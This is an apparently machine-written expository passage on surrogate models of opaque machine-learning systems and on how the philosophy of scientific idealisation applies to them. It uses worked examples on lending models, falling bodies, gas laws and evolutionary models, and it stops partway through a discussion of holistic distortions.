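# Surrogate models as approximations of opaque models: fidelity, idealisation and the philosophy of scientific modelling

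## Opaque models and the models fitted to imitate them

A surrogate model is a model that people fit to reproduce another model's outputs and then use in place of the original. Engineers build surrogates of computer simulations that take too long to run. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make machine-learning systems understandable, build them for systems whose route from input to output nobody can follow. A surrogate always differs from the model it replaces, usually by being much simpler, and its users know this. Philosophers of science considered the same situation long before machine learning, because physicists and economists have always worked with models they knew to be false in places, such as models of gases whose particles never interact or of buyers who never make mistakes. Since about 2019, writers on AI have drawn on that philosophical literature both to defend and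 to attack surrogates.

The running example is a lending model. A bank buys software that takes in an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and returns "approve" or "refuse". A refused applicant asks why, and the bank's staff cannot answer.

### What makes a model opaque

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. According to Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it. Roughly, these are the steps someone would have to check to justify the result. Humphreys lets them vary with the kind of process and even with the person. For example, one mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to count. Opacity is *essential* when the agent's own nature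 makes it impossible to know all of these elements. Humphreys had in mind large simulations, which run through so many operations so quickly that no person or group could in practice retrace them.

This definition is strict, since ignorance of one relevant step is enough to make a model opaque. It also makes opacity relative to a person and a time. The lending model may be opaque to the applicant but not to the engineer who wrote it, and someone who finds it opaque this year may understand it the next.

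An agent may lack the knowledge for different reasons, which many writers divide into three kinds, following Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification. Fleisher (2022) illustrates them in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. Some models are opaque because their owners keep the code secret, as with YouTube's recommendation algorithm or COMPAS, a commercial system that makes sentencing recommendations in criminal cases. Others are opaque to people without technical training, though a statistician could read them easily. Still others are too complex for anyone to understand, including their developers.

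Deep neural networks are the standard case of opacity from complexity. Each unit performs a simple calculation. It multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the results, and passes a signal on if the total exceeds a threshold. But large networks have hundreds of billions of connections, and a training procedure rather than a programmer sets the weights. So the developers can look up every weight and still not know what a given unit contributes to the result, or which feature of the world it tracks.

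Disclosure removes secrecy, and teaching or hiring an expert removes a lack of expertise. Neither does much about complexity, so only complexity gives rise to essential opacity in Humphreys's sense. The difference matters in practice because owners have reasons to present opacity they could remove as unavoidable. Companies and agencies often defend secrecy by saying that openness would let people game the system or would reveal trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that these arguments can also hide self-serving behaviour by decision-makers. Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* treats deliberate secrecy as the most consequential kind of opacity for similar reasons. It also describes a literacy gap, in which the vendor understands the system, the person it scores does not, and the official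 in charge may defer to a technical authority that he or she cannot evaluate. If the bank's lending model turned out to be a short scorecard that was kept secret, a surrogate would be much less useful than the scorecard itself.

Large language models are opaque on all three counts to most of their users. Asking a model to explain itself may not resolve this. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) points out that an instance of Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, also lacks clear access to its own underlying machinery. The post predicts that opacity will spread as organisations insert such models into processes whose steps a person could once follow.

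### What a surrogate is

Write *f* for the black box and *x* for an input, here one applicant's details. The black box's output is then *f*(*x*). A surrogate is a model *g* such that

g(x) ≈ f(x)

for the inputs of interest. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, uses the same formula and adds the requirement that *g* be simpler than *f*. To build one, a modeller needs a supply of inputs and the black box's output for each. The modeller need not look inside *f*, and need not know whether *f*'s outputs were right. Whether the applicants in fact repaid their loans plays no part in the fitting.

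The formula does not require *g* to be understandable. Some surrogates are small neural networks fitted to large ones to save memory and time, and they are still black boxes. To explain the opaque model, the modeller has to choose *g* from a family that people can read, such as short lists of if-then rules, small decision trees or weighted sums of a few features.

Surrogates also differ in scope. A *global* surrogate approximates the black box over its whole range of inputs, while a *local* surrogate approximates it only for inputs near a particular case. According to Páez, local methods are for explaining single decisions, and global ones are for giving a general idea of what the model does.

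Suppose the lending model's score rises with income up to £60,000 a year and is flat above that. A straight line fitted to the scores of applicants earning around £30,000 will slope upwards, and an applicant in that group may rightly conclude that a higher salary would have helped. Around £90,000 the best line is level, and the same conclusion would be wrong. Both lines are good local surrogates, but a single straight line across all incomes would be a mediocre global one, too shallow below £60,000 and too steep above it. LIME, the local method that Fleisher takes as the main example, likewise fits a weighted sum of features to the black box's outputs on altered copies of a single case. The modeller chooses how large a neighbourhood around the case to use, and the resulting explanation can depend on that choice.

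### Fidelity and accuracy

The sign ≈ needs a measure. *Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs agree with the black box's outputs on a stated set of inputs. *Accuracy* is how closely a model's outputs agree with the facts. For a model that sorts cases into classes, both are simple percentages over the same *n* cases, where *y* stands for what actually happened:

- fidelity of *g* to *f* = (number of cases with g(x) = f(x)) / n
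- accuracy of *g* = (number of cases with g(x) = y) / n

The table below shows ten invented loan applications. Suppose that the bank lent to all ten applicants as a test, whatever the model's output, so that each one either repaid or defaulted. An output is correct if it is "approve" for someone who repaid or "refuse" for someone who defaulted.

| Applicant | Black box | Surrogate | What happened | Surrogate matches black box | Surrogate matches facts |
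|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | approve | repaid | yes | yes |
| 2 | approve | approve | repaid | yes | yes |
| 3 | approve | approve | defaulted | yes | no |
| 4 | refuse | refuse | defaulted | yes | yes |
| 5 | approve | approve | repaid | yes | yes |
| 6 | refuse | refuse | repaid | yes | no |
| 7 | refuse | approve | defaulted | no | no |
| 8 | approve | approve | repaid | yes | yes |
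| 9 | approve | approve | defaulted | yes | no |
| 10 | refuse | refuse | defaulted | yes | yes |
| **Total** | | | | **9 of 10** | **6 of 10** |

The surrogate's fidelity is 90% and its accuracy 60%. The black box is right about seven of the ten applicants, and the surrogate reproduces its three mistakes (applicants 3, 6 and 9) and adds one of its own. A surrogate used to study the black box should reproduce such mistakes, because correcting them would make it less faithful to the lending model, even though it would improve the lending decisions.

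When the outputs are yes or no, a surrogate with 90% fidelity has an accuracy at most ten percentage points above or below the black box's, because only cases where the models disagree can make their accuracies differ. If the single disagreement had been on applicant 3, and the surrogate had been right, the surrogate would have scored eight out of ten and the black box seven.

In practice, a surrogate's fidelity can be higher or lower than its accuracy. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik defined the two measures much as above and applied both to decision trees they had fitted to neural networks. On a set of heart-disease records, the tree agreed with its network in 94.1% of test cases and with the true diagnosis in 81.8%, while the network agreed with the true diagnosis in 84.5%. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches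 of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the tree was right in 87.6% of test cases and agreed with its network in 85.7%.

When outputs are numbers, the usual score is R², the share of the variation in one set of values that another set accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. Fidelity and accuracy can differ even more here. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67, while an ordinary linear regression fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78. A simple formula for predicting insurance costs was therefore more accurate when fitted to the costs than when fitted to the network. This is one network on one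 dataset, so it shows that such a gap can occur but is little evidence of how often it does.

A surrogate's fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. Its linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 within that range but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without its set of inputs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explainable AI, accordingly lists a separate local version of fidelity, which evaluators compute only on inputs near the case in question.

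Engineers who work on simulation usually use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the real system, which is nearer to what this report calls accuracy. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) takes it as an axiom that a surrogate has strictly less fidelity than the model that generated its data. This is a sensible rule of thumb for physical simulations, because the surrogate loses the physics built into the original, but it does not hold for machine learning in general. On the richest tenth of the California data, where the network was outside its training range, Eshbaugh's linear surrogate predicted prices better than the network it imitated.

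### World, black box, surrogate

These two measures apply to two different relations. The black box is a model of the world, in this case of people who do or do not repay loans, and the surrogate is a model of the black box. Fleisher notes that a classifier is called a model because it represents a relation between features of a case and the probability of some fact about it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, distinguishes the "Model-World question" of how the black box represents and distorts some phenomenon in the world from the "Model-Model question" of how the surrogate represents and distorts the black box.

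Surrogates differ from the simple models of ordinary science in their target, the thing people use them to learn about. A physicist's crude and detailed models of a gas are both about the gas, but a surrogate's target, as Páez stresses, is another model. That model, the black box, is seldom built to represent causes; in most applications it uses whatever correlations improve its predictions.

Confusing the two links leads to bad inferences. Suppose a surrogate of the lending model is a small decision tree whose first branch divides applicants by postcode. If fidelity is high, the bank can infer that the lending model's outputs vary with postcode. To infer that people in those postcodes default more often, it would also need evidence that the lending model's predictions about them are accurate. A subtler mistake can occur within the Model-Model link, because the lending model might ignore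 postcode and rely on something correlated with it, such as the length of a person's credit history. Agreement on outputs does not establish mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether the surrogate correctly represents what the lending model uses.

### What people use surrogates for

Philosophers discuss surrogate models most often as a way to explain decisions. An applicant refused a loan wants to know what to change, and the bank's compliance officer wants to know whether the model gives weight to race or sex. Developers want to catch models that are right for the wrong reasons. Fleisher cites a well-known case in which a classifier reliably told pictures of wolves from pictures of huskies, but a LIME surrogate indicated that the classifier was relying on the snow in the background. Its accuracy on the original pictures would not have revealed this, because in those pictures the snow did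 go with the wolves.

Emulators are surrogates for slow simulations. A modeller runs the simulation at a limited number of carefully chosen settings and fits a fast model to the results, then uses that model to estimate the results at settings in between. The emulator has to be fast and match the simulation closely, but it doesn't have to be understandable. Páez observes that both the emulator and the simulation may be opaque. The main concern is that the emulator may be inaccurate at settings where the modeller did not run the simulation.

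Auditors, finally, use surrogates to study systems that they cannot open. Much of the research on how language models work needs access to their internals, which companies withhold when they offer a model only through a paid interface. Academics therefore study open models, which are surrogates in a loose sense because nobody fitted them to imitate the closed ones, and hope that the findings carry over. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested whether they do. They put yes-or-no reading questions to open models from the Llama and Qwen families and to the closed models GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and compared how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no". Then they deleted the text one sentence at a time and compared how far each deletion moved the answer. The median squared correlation between open and closed models was 0.67 for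 the answers and 0.40 for the effects of the deletions, so two models often agreed on an answer while depending on different sentences to reach it. Some of the agreement on answers came simply from both models being right.

An auditor who looked only at the first number would have thought the open model a decent stand-in. Making a surrogate more like its black box would help, but only up to a point. Páez remarks that a simple surrogate that lost all its simplifications would become the black box it was supposed to explain. The differences are therefore part of what makes a surrogate useful, which leaves the question of what anyone may conclude about a black box from a model known to differ from it.

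## The difference between an approximation and an idealisation

Suppose the refused applicant earns £30,000. The bank's staff might explain that at this income each extra £1,000 adds about three points to the lending model's score, which is a slightly inexact statement about the lending model. Or they might use a surrogate, a weighted sum of income and debts, to work out what the applicant should change. They are then reasoning about a second model and trusting that its properties carry over to the lending model.

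Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, gives the two practices separate names:

- An *approximation* is an inexact description of the target system.
- An *idealisation* is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe some aspects of the target.

An approximation refers only to the target, while an idealisation introduces something else to refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates this with a pendulum on a wall. Someone who says its period is roughly two seconds is approximating, but someone who imagines a pendulum with a weightless string and all its mass at one point, and applies the results to the one on the wall, is idealising.

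Norton offers this as a convention, because scientists and philosophers use the two words loosely and often interchangeably. It sets no limit on the size of the error. An error of 10% may be excellent for one purpose and useless for another, and Norton asks only that the same standard apply to approximations and idealisations of a given target. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, add that a standard can depend on purpose without being arbitrary. For example, whether astronomers may replace the sine of a small angle with the angle itself depends on how finely they can measure.

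### A body falling through air

Norton's first example is a body of unit mass that falls through a weakly resisting medium. Its speed *v* changes at the rate

dv/dt = g − kv

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *k* measures how strongly the medium resists. Resistance grows with speed, so the body speeds up less and less. If it starts from rest, its speed at time *t* is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

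Early in the fall the first term is much larger than the rest, and the speed is close to

v(t) = gt

The table compares the two formulas for g = 9.8 metres per second squared and k = 0.1 per second.

| Time (seconds) | Exact speed (m/s) | gt (m/s) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.98 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9.33 | 9.8 | 5% |
| 5 | 38.6 | 49 | 27% |
| 10 | 61.9 | 98 | 58% |

While the error is small it is roughly half of *kt*, so the formula stays good for longer in a thinner medium.

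So far, v = gt is only an approximation, a close but false description of a body falling through air. We get an idealisation if we imagine a second body of the same mass falling in a vacuum. The formula describes the second body's fall exactly, and that fall in turn describes the fall through air inexactly, with the same numbers and errors as before.

However, the vacuum body has properties that the approximation doesn't need. It speeds up for ever, while the body in air never quite reaches g/k, or 98 metres per second. Using v = gt only for the first second implies nothing about top speeds, but someone who reasons freely about the vacuum body might wrongly conclude that the real body has no limit to its speed.

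An approximation can also become more accurate without describing any plausible system exactly. Adding the second term of the series gives 9.31 metres per second after one second, an error of about 0.2%. A body that followed this two-term formula exactly would begin to slow down after ten seconds, stop after twenty and then move upwards. We can use the formula without imagining such a body.

The second system need not resemble the target in every way, so the same object can be a good idealisation for one use and a bad one for another. According to Norton, a clay brick can be an idealisation of a wooden block for studying how the block stacks, but it may fail for studying how the block floats. Similarly, Luo and Chua's stick figure may be close enough to a person for studying how the arms and legs swing in walking, but it is no help with facial expressions.

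### Promotion and demotion

Norton calls the step from an idealisation to an approximation *demotion*. It means discarding the second system and keeping the inexact description taken from it. This is always possible. For example, we can stop considering the body falling in a vacuum and keep v = gt.

*Promotion* goes the other way, from an inexact description to a system that fits it exactly, and it can fail. It usually involves treating the target as one of a series of systems and positing a further system, the *limit system*, at the end of the series. For the falling body, the medium gets thinner and thinner along the series, and the limit system is a body falling in a vacuum. Promotion works here because a vacuum is possible and a body falling in one has the speed that the formula gives.

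A colony of bacteria shows how the step from an approximation to an idealisation can fail. Under favourable conditions the colony grows roughly as n(t) = n(0)e^(kt), where *n* is the number of bacteria and *k* is the growth rate. The formula is inexact because it almost never gives a whole number, but the fractional error shrinks as the colony grows. An infinite colony would still not obey the formula exactly, because with infinitely many bacteria it reduces to "infinity = infinity" and describes no growth.

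Norton analyses the problem with three shapes, each of which starts as a sphere of radius 1. He considers their ratio of surface area to volume, which starts at 3.

Suppose the sphere grows into a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. If the cylindrical part has length *a*, the area is 2πa + 4π and the volume is πa + 4π/3. The ratio of area to volume is about 2.12 when *a* is 10 and 2.01 when *a* is 100, and it approaches 2 as *a* grows. The limit system is an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is also 2, so the approximation can be promoted to an idealisation.

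If the sphere instead grows evenly in all directions, its ratio of surface area to volume at radius *r* is 3/r, which approaches 0. But there is no infinite sphere, because a sphere is the set of points at some fixed distance from a centre, and no point in space is infinitely far from another. So 0 is a good approximation of the ratio for very large spheres, although it is not a property of any sphere.

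Finally, suppose that the sphere stretches in one direction only and becomes a long ellipsoid. If *a* is half its length, its volume is 4πa/3 and its area approaches π²a, so the ratio of area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The limit system exists and is again the infinite cylinder, but the cylinder's ratio is 2. The capsule's rounded ends stay the same size and contribute less to its ratio as it lengthens, whereas the ellipsoid tapers along its whole length however long it gets. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give a value about 15% too low, and lengthening the ellipsoid further would not remove the error.

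### The dispute over infinite systems

Norton is mainly concerned with physics, where promoting an approximation to an idealisation has more serious consequences. A boiling kettle contains a finite number of particles, yet physicists often hold that boiling and other phase transitions can occur only in infinite systems. They hold this because, in the theory, the quantities that describe a finite system vary smoothly with temperature, and sharp jumps appear only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, in *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, trace the current debate to a 2002 book by the philosopher Robert Batterman, after which several philosophers defended infinite idealisations as indispensable to some explanations.

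Norton replies that the jump requires a limit but not an infinite system. In his toy example, a particle of type *n* produces the potential (x/L)^(2n), where *x* is position and *L* is a fixed length. Every such curve is smooth. When *n* is 100, the value is below one billionth at 0.9L and about 190 million at 1.1L. As *n* grows, the curves approach a well with a flat floor and vertical walls. This well describes the curves for large *n* extremely accurately, and no particle with infinite *n* is required. Similarly, boiling in a real kettle is a change so fast that nobody could tell it from a jump. Norton points out that a true jump would refute the theory that matter consists of finitely many atoms.

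Norton also shows that an infinite chain of masses joined by springs, unlike any finite chain, can start moving from rest with no cause, in violation of energy conservation. In another case, physicists let the particles of a body become ever smaller and more numerous while the total volume of matter stays fixed. This process does not have a uniform spread of matter as its limit. Norton compares it to halftone printing, in which a square divides into ever finer black and white cells. Some points keep switching between black and white, so the series never settles into a grey square.

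The argument against promotion in these cases is that physicists have to work out the limiting properties before they can know whether an infinite system shares them. A system that shares them adds nothing to what physicists already know about the target, and one that doesn't misleads them. In *Infinite Idealizations*, Norton (2012) applies the same analysis to the reversible processes of thermodynamics, which he takes to approximate processes lasting arbitrarily long but finite times. Recent work on phase transitions has tended to support him. *Explaining universality* argues that physicists can explain why very different materials behave alike near a critical point without infinite systems, and Luo and Chua agree that a large but finite number of molecules is enough.

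One defence of infinite idealisations comes from biology. Geneticists often leave out genetic drift, the part of evolution due to chance, and justify this by assuming an infinite population. Strevens, in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, accepts that nobody can simply set the population to infinity, because with infinitely many organisms of each of two types, A and B, the share that are A is undefined. Counting As and Bs alternately gives a half, while counting two As for every B gives two thirds.

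Strevens's solution is to remove the headcount from the model before taking the limit. Each finite population size gets a model that contains only the shares of A and B and the probability of each possible share in the next generation. If the expected share of A is 60%, the probabilities cluster more tightly around 60% as the population grows, and in the limit all the probability is at 60%. The result is a complete model without drift, and building it doesn't require an infinite population.

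Norton could object that such a model contains no infinite population. Strevens grants this and answers that scientists treat the model as one of an infinite population by convention. He thinks the convention is useful because setting a quantity to zero or infinity is a recognised way to signal that some factor makes no difference. He also thinks Norton's approach reduces driftless models to calculating devices, when geneticists use them to explain things. For example, the sickle-cell gene persists where malaria is common because a single copy protects against the disease, and chance plays no part in that explanation.

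This is a good reason to count the driftless model as a model in its own right. It is a weaker reason to call the population infinite, because the benefit Strevens identifies is to communication. It does not justify drawing further conclusions from what an infinite population would be like, which is the practice Norton objected to.

### Surrogates as approximations and as idealisations

Norton's paper is about physics, and this report extends its distinction to surrogate models below. Writers on explainable AI do not always distinguish approximations from idealisations. Sullivan, for instance, defines idealisations as intentional distortions and counts the approximations in explainable AI among them.

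The lending model's score levels off at an income of £60,000. Suppose that, with an applicant's other details held fixed, the score is roughly 300 points plus 3 for every £1,000 of income up to that level, and 480 from there on. "Near £30,000, the score rises by about 3 points per £1,000" is then an approximation. It refers only to the lending model. The staff can check it by changing the income on the form and running the application again, and they could have found it that way without fitting a surrogate.

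How exact the statement has to be depends on its use. Suppose the applicant scores 390 and needs 400. At 3 points per £1,000, a raise of about £3,330 would be enough. If the true figure were 2.5 points, the applicant would need £4,000. The error matters a good deal to someone about to negotiate a salary, but hardly at all to someone who wants to know whether income affects the score.

Now suppose that the staff fit a linear model to the scores of applicants near £30,000 and get

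g(x) = 300 + 3 × (income in thousands of pounds)

If they treat *g* as a stand-in for the lending model and draw their conclusions from it, they are idealising. Like the vacuum body, *g* has properties that go beyond the approximation. It has no ceiling and returns a score for any income. At £90,000 it gives 570 points, while the lending model gives 480.

Unlike some limit systems in physics, such as an infinite sphere, a surrogate always exists, because somebody has fitted it and stored it on a computer. Norton allows mathematical objects to serve as idealising systems, so a formula or a decision tree qualifies. A surrogate also counts as distinct from its target. Fleisher describes explainable AI as using a separate explanation system that functions in a completely different way from the original.

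Promotion can therefore fail only as it did with the ellipsoid, where the second system exists but lacks the property people want to read off it. The single straight line fitted across all incomes fails in this way. If incomes are spread evenly from zero to £120,000, the line that minimises the squared errors rises by 1.5 points per £1,000, which is wrong for every applicant. "About 3 points per £1,000" remains a good approximation near £30,000, but it is not true of this surrogate.

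The opposite mistake is to attribute to the lending model a property that only the surrogate has. The local surrogate *g* has the right slope at £30,000, so promotion succeeded. But it would be wrong to infer from *g* that the lending model's score never levels off, because it does. This mistake is easy to make with readable surrogates, since people build them for others to inspect and draw conclusions from.

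Norton's advice to do without the second system applies only partly to surrogates. In the physics cases, the approximation comes first and the infinite system adds nothing to it. With surrogates, the modeller usually fits *g* first and then reads approximations off it. A black box with fifty inputs has far too many local slopes for anyone to consider each one, and a surrogate, unlike the infinite system, can help the modeller choose which are worth stating.

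The staff can then use demotion to check the surrogate, by restating a property of *g* as a claim about the lending model and testing it there. "*g* has no ceiling" becomes "the lending model's score keeps rising above £60,000", and two test applications, at £70,000 and £90,000, are enough to refute it. The check is harder when the property concerns how the surrogate reaches its outputs, as with the decision tree that splits first on postcode. The claim is then about mechanistic faithfulness, and the staff may be unable to settle it however many applications they run.

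## When a distortion in a model is justified

The staff's local surrogate is badly wrong about high earners, but this does not harm an applicant on £30,000. Scientists deliberately introduce errors of this kind into their models. In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg (2007) calls any intentional distortion of a scientific theory an idealisation, whether or not it involves a second system in Norton's sense, and most writers on the justification of idealisations use the term the same way. Weisberg found many different justifications in thirty years of literature, with little sign of agreement.

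### The ideal gas law and its correction

Almost everyone in the debate discusses the ideal gas law. For one mole of gas, which is a fixed number of molecules, the law is

P = RT/V

where *P* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *T* the absolute temperature and *R* a constant. Physicists derive it by assuming that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on one another. Both assumptions are false of every real gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for them with two constants that differ from gas to gas:

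P = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

The constant *b* represents the space the molecules take up, which raises the pressure, and *a* represents the attraction between them, which lowers it. If both are zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law. For carbon dioxide, *a* is about 3.64 bar litres² per mole² and *b* is about 0.0427 litres per mole. The table compares the two equations at 300 K, or 27°C.

| Volume of one mole (litres) | Ideal gas law (bar) | Van der Waals (bar) | Difference |
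|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 | 1.014 | 1.010 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 4.99 | 4.89 | 2% |
| 1 | 24.9 | 22.4 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 49.9 | 40.0 | 25% |

The first row is close to ordinary atmospheric pressure. The van der Waals equation is also an idealisation, since, as Luo and Chua note, it still treats molecules as featureless hard spheres. But it comes closer to measured pressures than the ideal gas law does and, unlike that law, predicts that a gas can condense into a liquid.

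Nobody in the debate objects to using the ideal gas law for the thin gas in the first row of the table. The participants disagree about why it is acceptable there, and therefore about how far down the table it stays acceptable.

### Adding the detail back

The oldest of these justifications, *Galilean idealisation*, comes from a 1985 paper by the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who named it after Galileo. A modeller simplifies a problem that is too hard to solve in full, and later checks the simplification by putting the complications back. Galileo wanted to know how bodies fall when nothing resists them. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) recounts that he had no vacuum, so he studied fall with as little resistance as he could get and assumed that fall in a vacuum would be much the same.

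McMullin's main example is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr had the electron orbit a fixed nucleus and ignored relativity, although the electron moves fast enough for relativity to matter. The Rydberg constant governs the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, and the model's value for it still matched the measured one to three figures. Arnold Sommerfeld then added relativity, which let the model also predict the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum.

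McMullin took the success of Sommerfeld's correction as evidence that Bohr's model was roughly true. *Models, Idealisations, and Realism* (Saatsi 2015) quotes his reasoning. Sommerfeld made the correction on the assumption that the atom really was something like the model. If the model had merely happened to fit the data, there would be no reason to expect a correction based on that assumption to yield a successful new prediction. The argument depends on the correction having a reason behind it, and McMullin distrusted corrections that physicists adopt only because they improve the fit, however good the resulting predictions.

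The constants *a* and *b* pass this test, because each stands for something that real molecules have. They also show a risk in restoring details one at a time. Correcting the half-litre case for the size of the molecules alone gives a pressure of 54.5 bar, which is further from 40.0 than the ideal gas law's 49.9. The correction is sound, but a modeller who kept only corrections that improved the prediction would have rejected it.

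The philosopher Robert Batterman has remarked that it is odd for a distortion to be acceptable only because scientists expect to remove it. On Weisberg's reading of Galilean idealisation, a simplification is no longer justified once scientists have the computing power or the mathematics to do without it. That cannot fully account for the ideal gas law, which people still use even though the less simplified van der Waals equation is more than a century old and takes seconds to solve.

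### Leaving out what makes no difference

In his 2008 book *Depth*, Michael Strevens gives an account on which such a distortion can be permanent. A cause is a *difference-maker* for a phenomenon if, when we remove it from a correct causal model, the model no longer entails that the phenomenon occurs. To explain the phenomenon, we start from a true causal model and remove whatever it doesn't need to entail that the phenomenon occurs. According to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a cause must pass this test as well as influence the phenomenon to be part of the explanation. An idealised model then adds false statements about the causes that failed the test, for example by setting them to zero.

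Strevens's standard case is a model of a gas that leaves out collisions between molecules. The Montreal Review's *Depth* explains that collisions may influence the gas but make no difference to whether it obeys Boyle's law, the part of the ideal gas law that relates pressure to volume. The model therefore distorts nothing that matters to the explanation. Weisberg calls this *minimalist idealisation*. Its purpose is to isolate the important causes, so there is no reason to remove it later.

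But how do we find out which causes can go? Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, answer for gases with a formula called the virial expansion. For one mole it reads

PV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

Keeping only the 1 on the right gives the ideal gas law. *B* comes from interactions between pairs of molecules, *C* from interactions among three, and so on. Physicists can calculate each from more detailed assumptions about the forces. As the volume grows, every term after the 1 shrinks towards zero.

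Putting in numbers shows which terms to keep. The van der Waals equation has an expansion of this form, with *B* = *b* − *a*/*RT* and *C* = *b*². For carbon dioxide at 300 K, *B* is about −0.103 litres per mole and *C* about 0.0018 litres² per mole². At 24.6 litres per mole, the *B* term is −0.004 and the *C* term about three millionths, so we can drop both if 1% accuracy is enough. At half a litre per mole, the *B* term is −0.207 and we need to keep it. The *C* term is 0.007, and omitting it and all later terms gives a pressure of 39.6 bar instead of 40.0, an error of 1%.

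Whether a cause makes a difference depends on how precisely we describe the phenomenon. Intermolecular forces lower the pressure of the thin gas by about four millibars, so they make a difference to its exact pressure but not to the fact that its pressure roughly doubles when its volume halves. We therefore can't apply Strevens's test until we specify exactly what needs explaining.

Accurate predictions also do not show that each omitted cause is unimportant. In the van der Waals equation, *B* is zero for carbon dioxide at about 1,026 K, and the ideal gas law is less than 1% off even at half a litre per mole. Yet at that density the size of the molecules raises the pressure by about 16 bar, and their attraction lowers it by about 15. The law fits well because these two omitted effects nearly cancel, so the good fit does not show that the molecules hardly attract each other.

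### Using several models, or one pattern among many

Both accounts so far assume a single model of a phenomenon, which is either on its way to completeness or stripped to its essentials. Weisberg's third kind, *multiple-models idealisation*, drops this assumption. Rohwer and Rice give a reason that goes back to the biologist Richard Levins, which is that the qualities modellers want from a model compete with each other. For instance, a more precise model usually applies to fewer cases. So modellers build several models that contradict one another and do not expect a single best one to emerge. The US National Weather Service forecasts with three incompatible models because it has found that they predict better together. Better prediction is a good justification in forecasting, but it is less help to someone who wants to know why it rained, because it gives no basis for choosing between the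 models where they conflict.

According to Angela Potochnik's *Idealization and Many Aims*, the world is too complicated for any one account, and scientists look for *causal patterns* in it. These patterns, which are what each such model might be right about, are regularities of limited range, sometimes with exceptions, that show how changing one thing would change another. A single event fits many of them. When a can of hairspray heats up in a parked car, the rising pressure in the can fits the ideal gas law. The rising temperature in the car fits the pattern of the greenhouse effect, because sunlight gets in through the windows more easily than infrared radiation gets out. Someone interested in one pattern can simplify the other away.

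On this view a modeller may distort even difference-makers, which Strevens does not allow. For example, to explain how natural selection produced a trait, biologists may assume an infinite population even where chance affected the outcome, provided chance did not outweigh selection. The same assumption would be useless in a study of chance. So a false assumption is acceptable if its distance from the truth is insignificant given its role in the model and the model's purpose.

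Potochnik's standard is more permissive than Strevens's test when applied to the table. At one litre per mole, attraction between molecules changes the pressure by several bar, but she could still use the ideal gas law to explain why heating the gas raises its pressure. She decides case by case how large the discrepancy can become before the gas no longer fits the pattern, and the most definite general answer is "some, but not too much". Her one firm requirement is that the pattern be present in the phenomenon itself, whatever the interests of the person asking.

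Some models are not meant to represent a particular phenomenon. Rohwer and Rice discuss the Hawk-Dove game, which biologists introduced to explain why animals of the same species so often fight with restraint. Two animals compete for a resource worth *V*. Hawks fight until one is injured and loses *C*, which is larger than *V*, while doves give way to hawks and share with other doves. A hawk gains *V* against a dove, but two hawks gain (*V* − *C*)/2 each on average, which is a loss. The population settles where both strategies do equally well, which is when the share of hawks is *V*/*C*. If *C* is twice *V*, half the animals are doves. Rohwer and Rice argue that this shows how selection acting on individuals *could* produce restraint. It does not show that selection did so in any species, and adding detail about one species would not help explain why restraint is so common.

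### Distortions that pervade a model

Strevens's account works only if a model divides into an accurate part and an inaccurate but harmless part. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (Rice 2018) argues that many good models do not divide this way, because their false assumptions run through the whole model and its mathematics depends on them.

One of Rice's examples is a 2010 study of eiders, sea ducks that spend the Arctic winter diving for mussels. Diving is most profitable in the middle of the tidal cycle, when the current is slack, but the ducks dive most at the beginning and end, when the current is strong. The biologists divided a 372-minute cycle into one-minute steps. At each step a duck could rest on the water, dive, or climb onto the ice, and the model tracked its energy stores and stomach contents. The schedule with the greatest net energy gain over the whole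 cycle resembled the ducks' actual behaviour. It fitted better than the schedules from two simpler models, one based only on the time available and the other only on the profitability of each dive.

A model of this type infers the ducks' actual behaviour from the best schedule by assuming that natural selection has brought the population to the optimum. According to Rice, that usually means assuming an infinite population, asexual reproduction, offspring exactly like their parents and selection pressures that never change. These assumptions misdescribe selection, which is supposed to be the difference-maker. The biologists cannot drop them and keep the rest of the model, because the statistical theorems behind the result require them.

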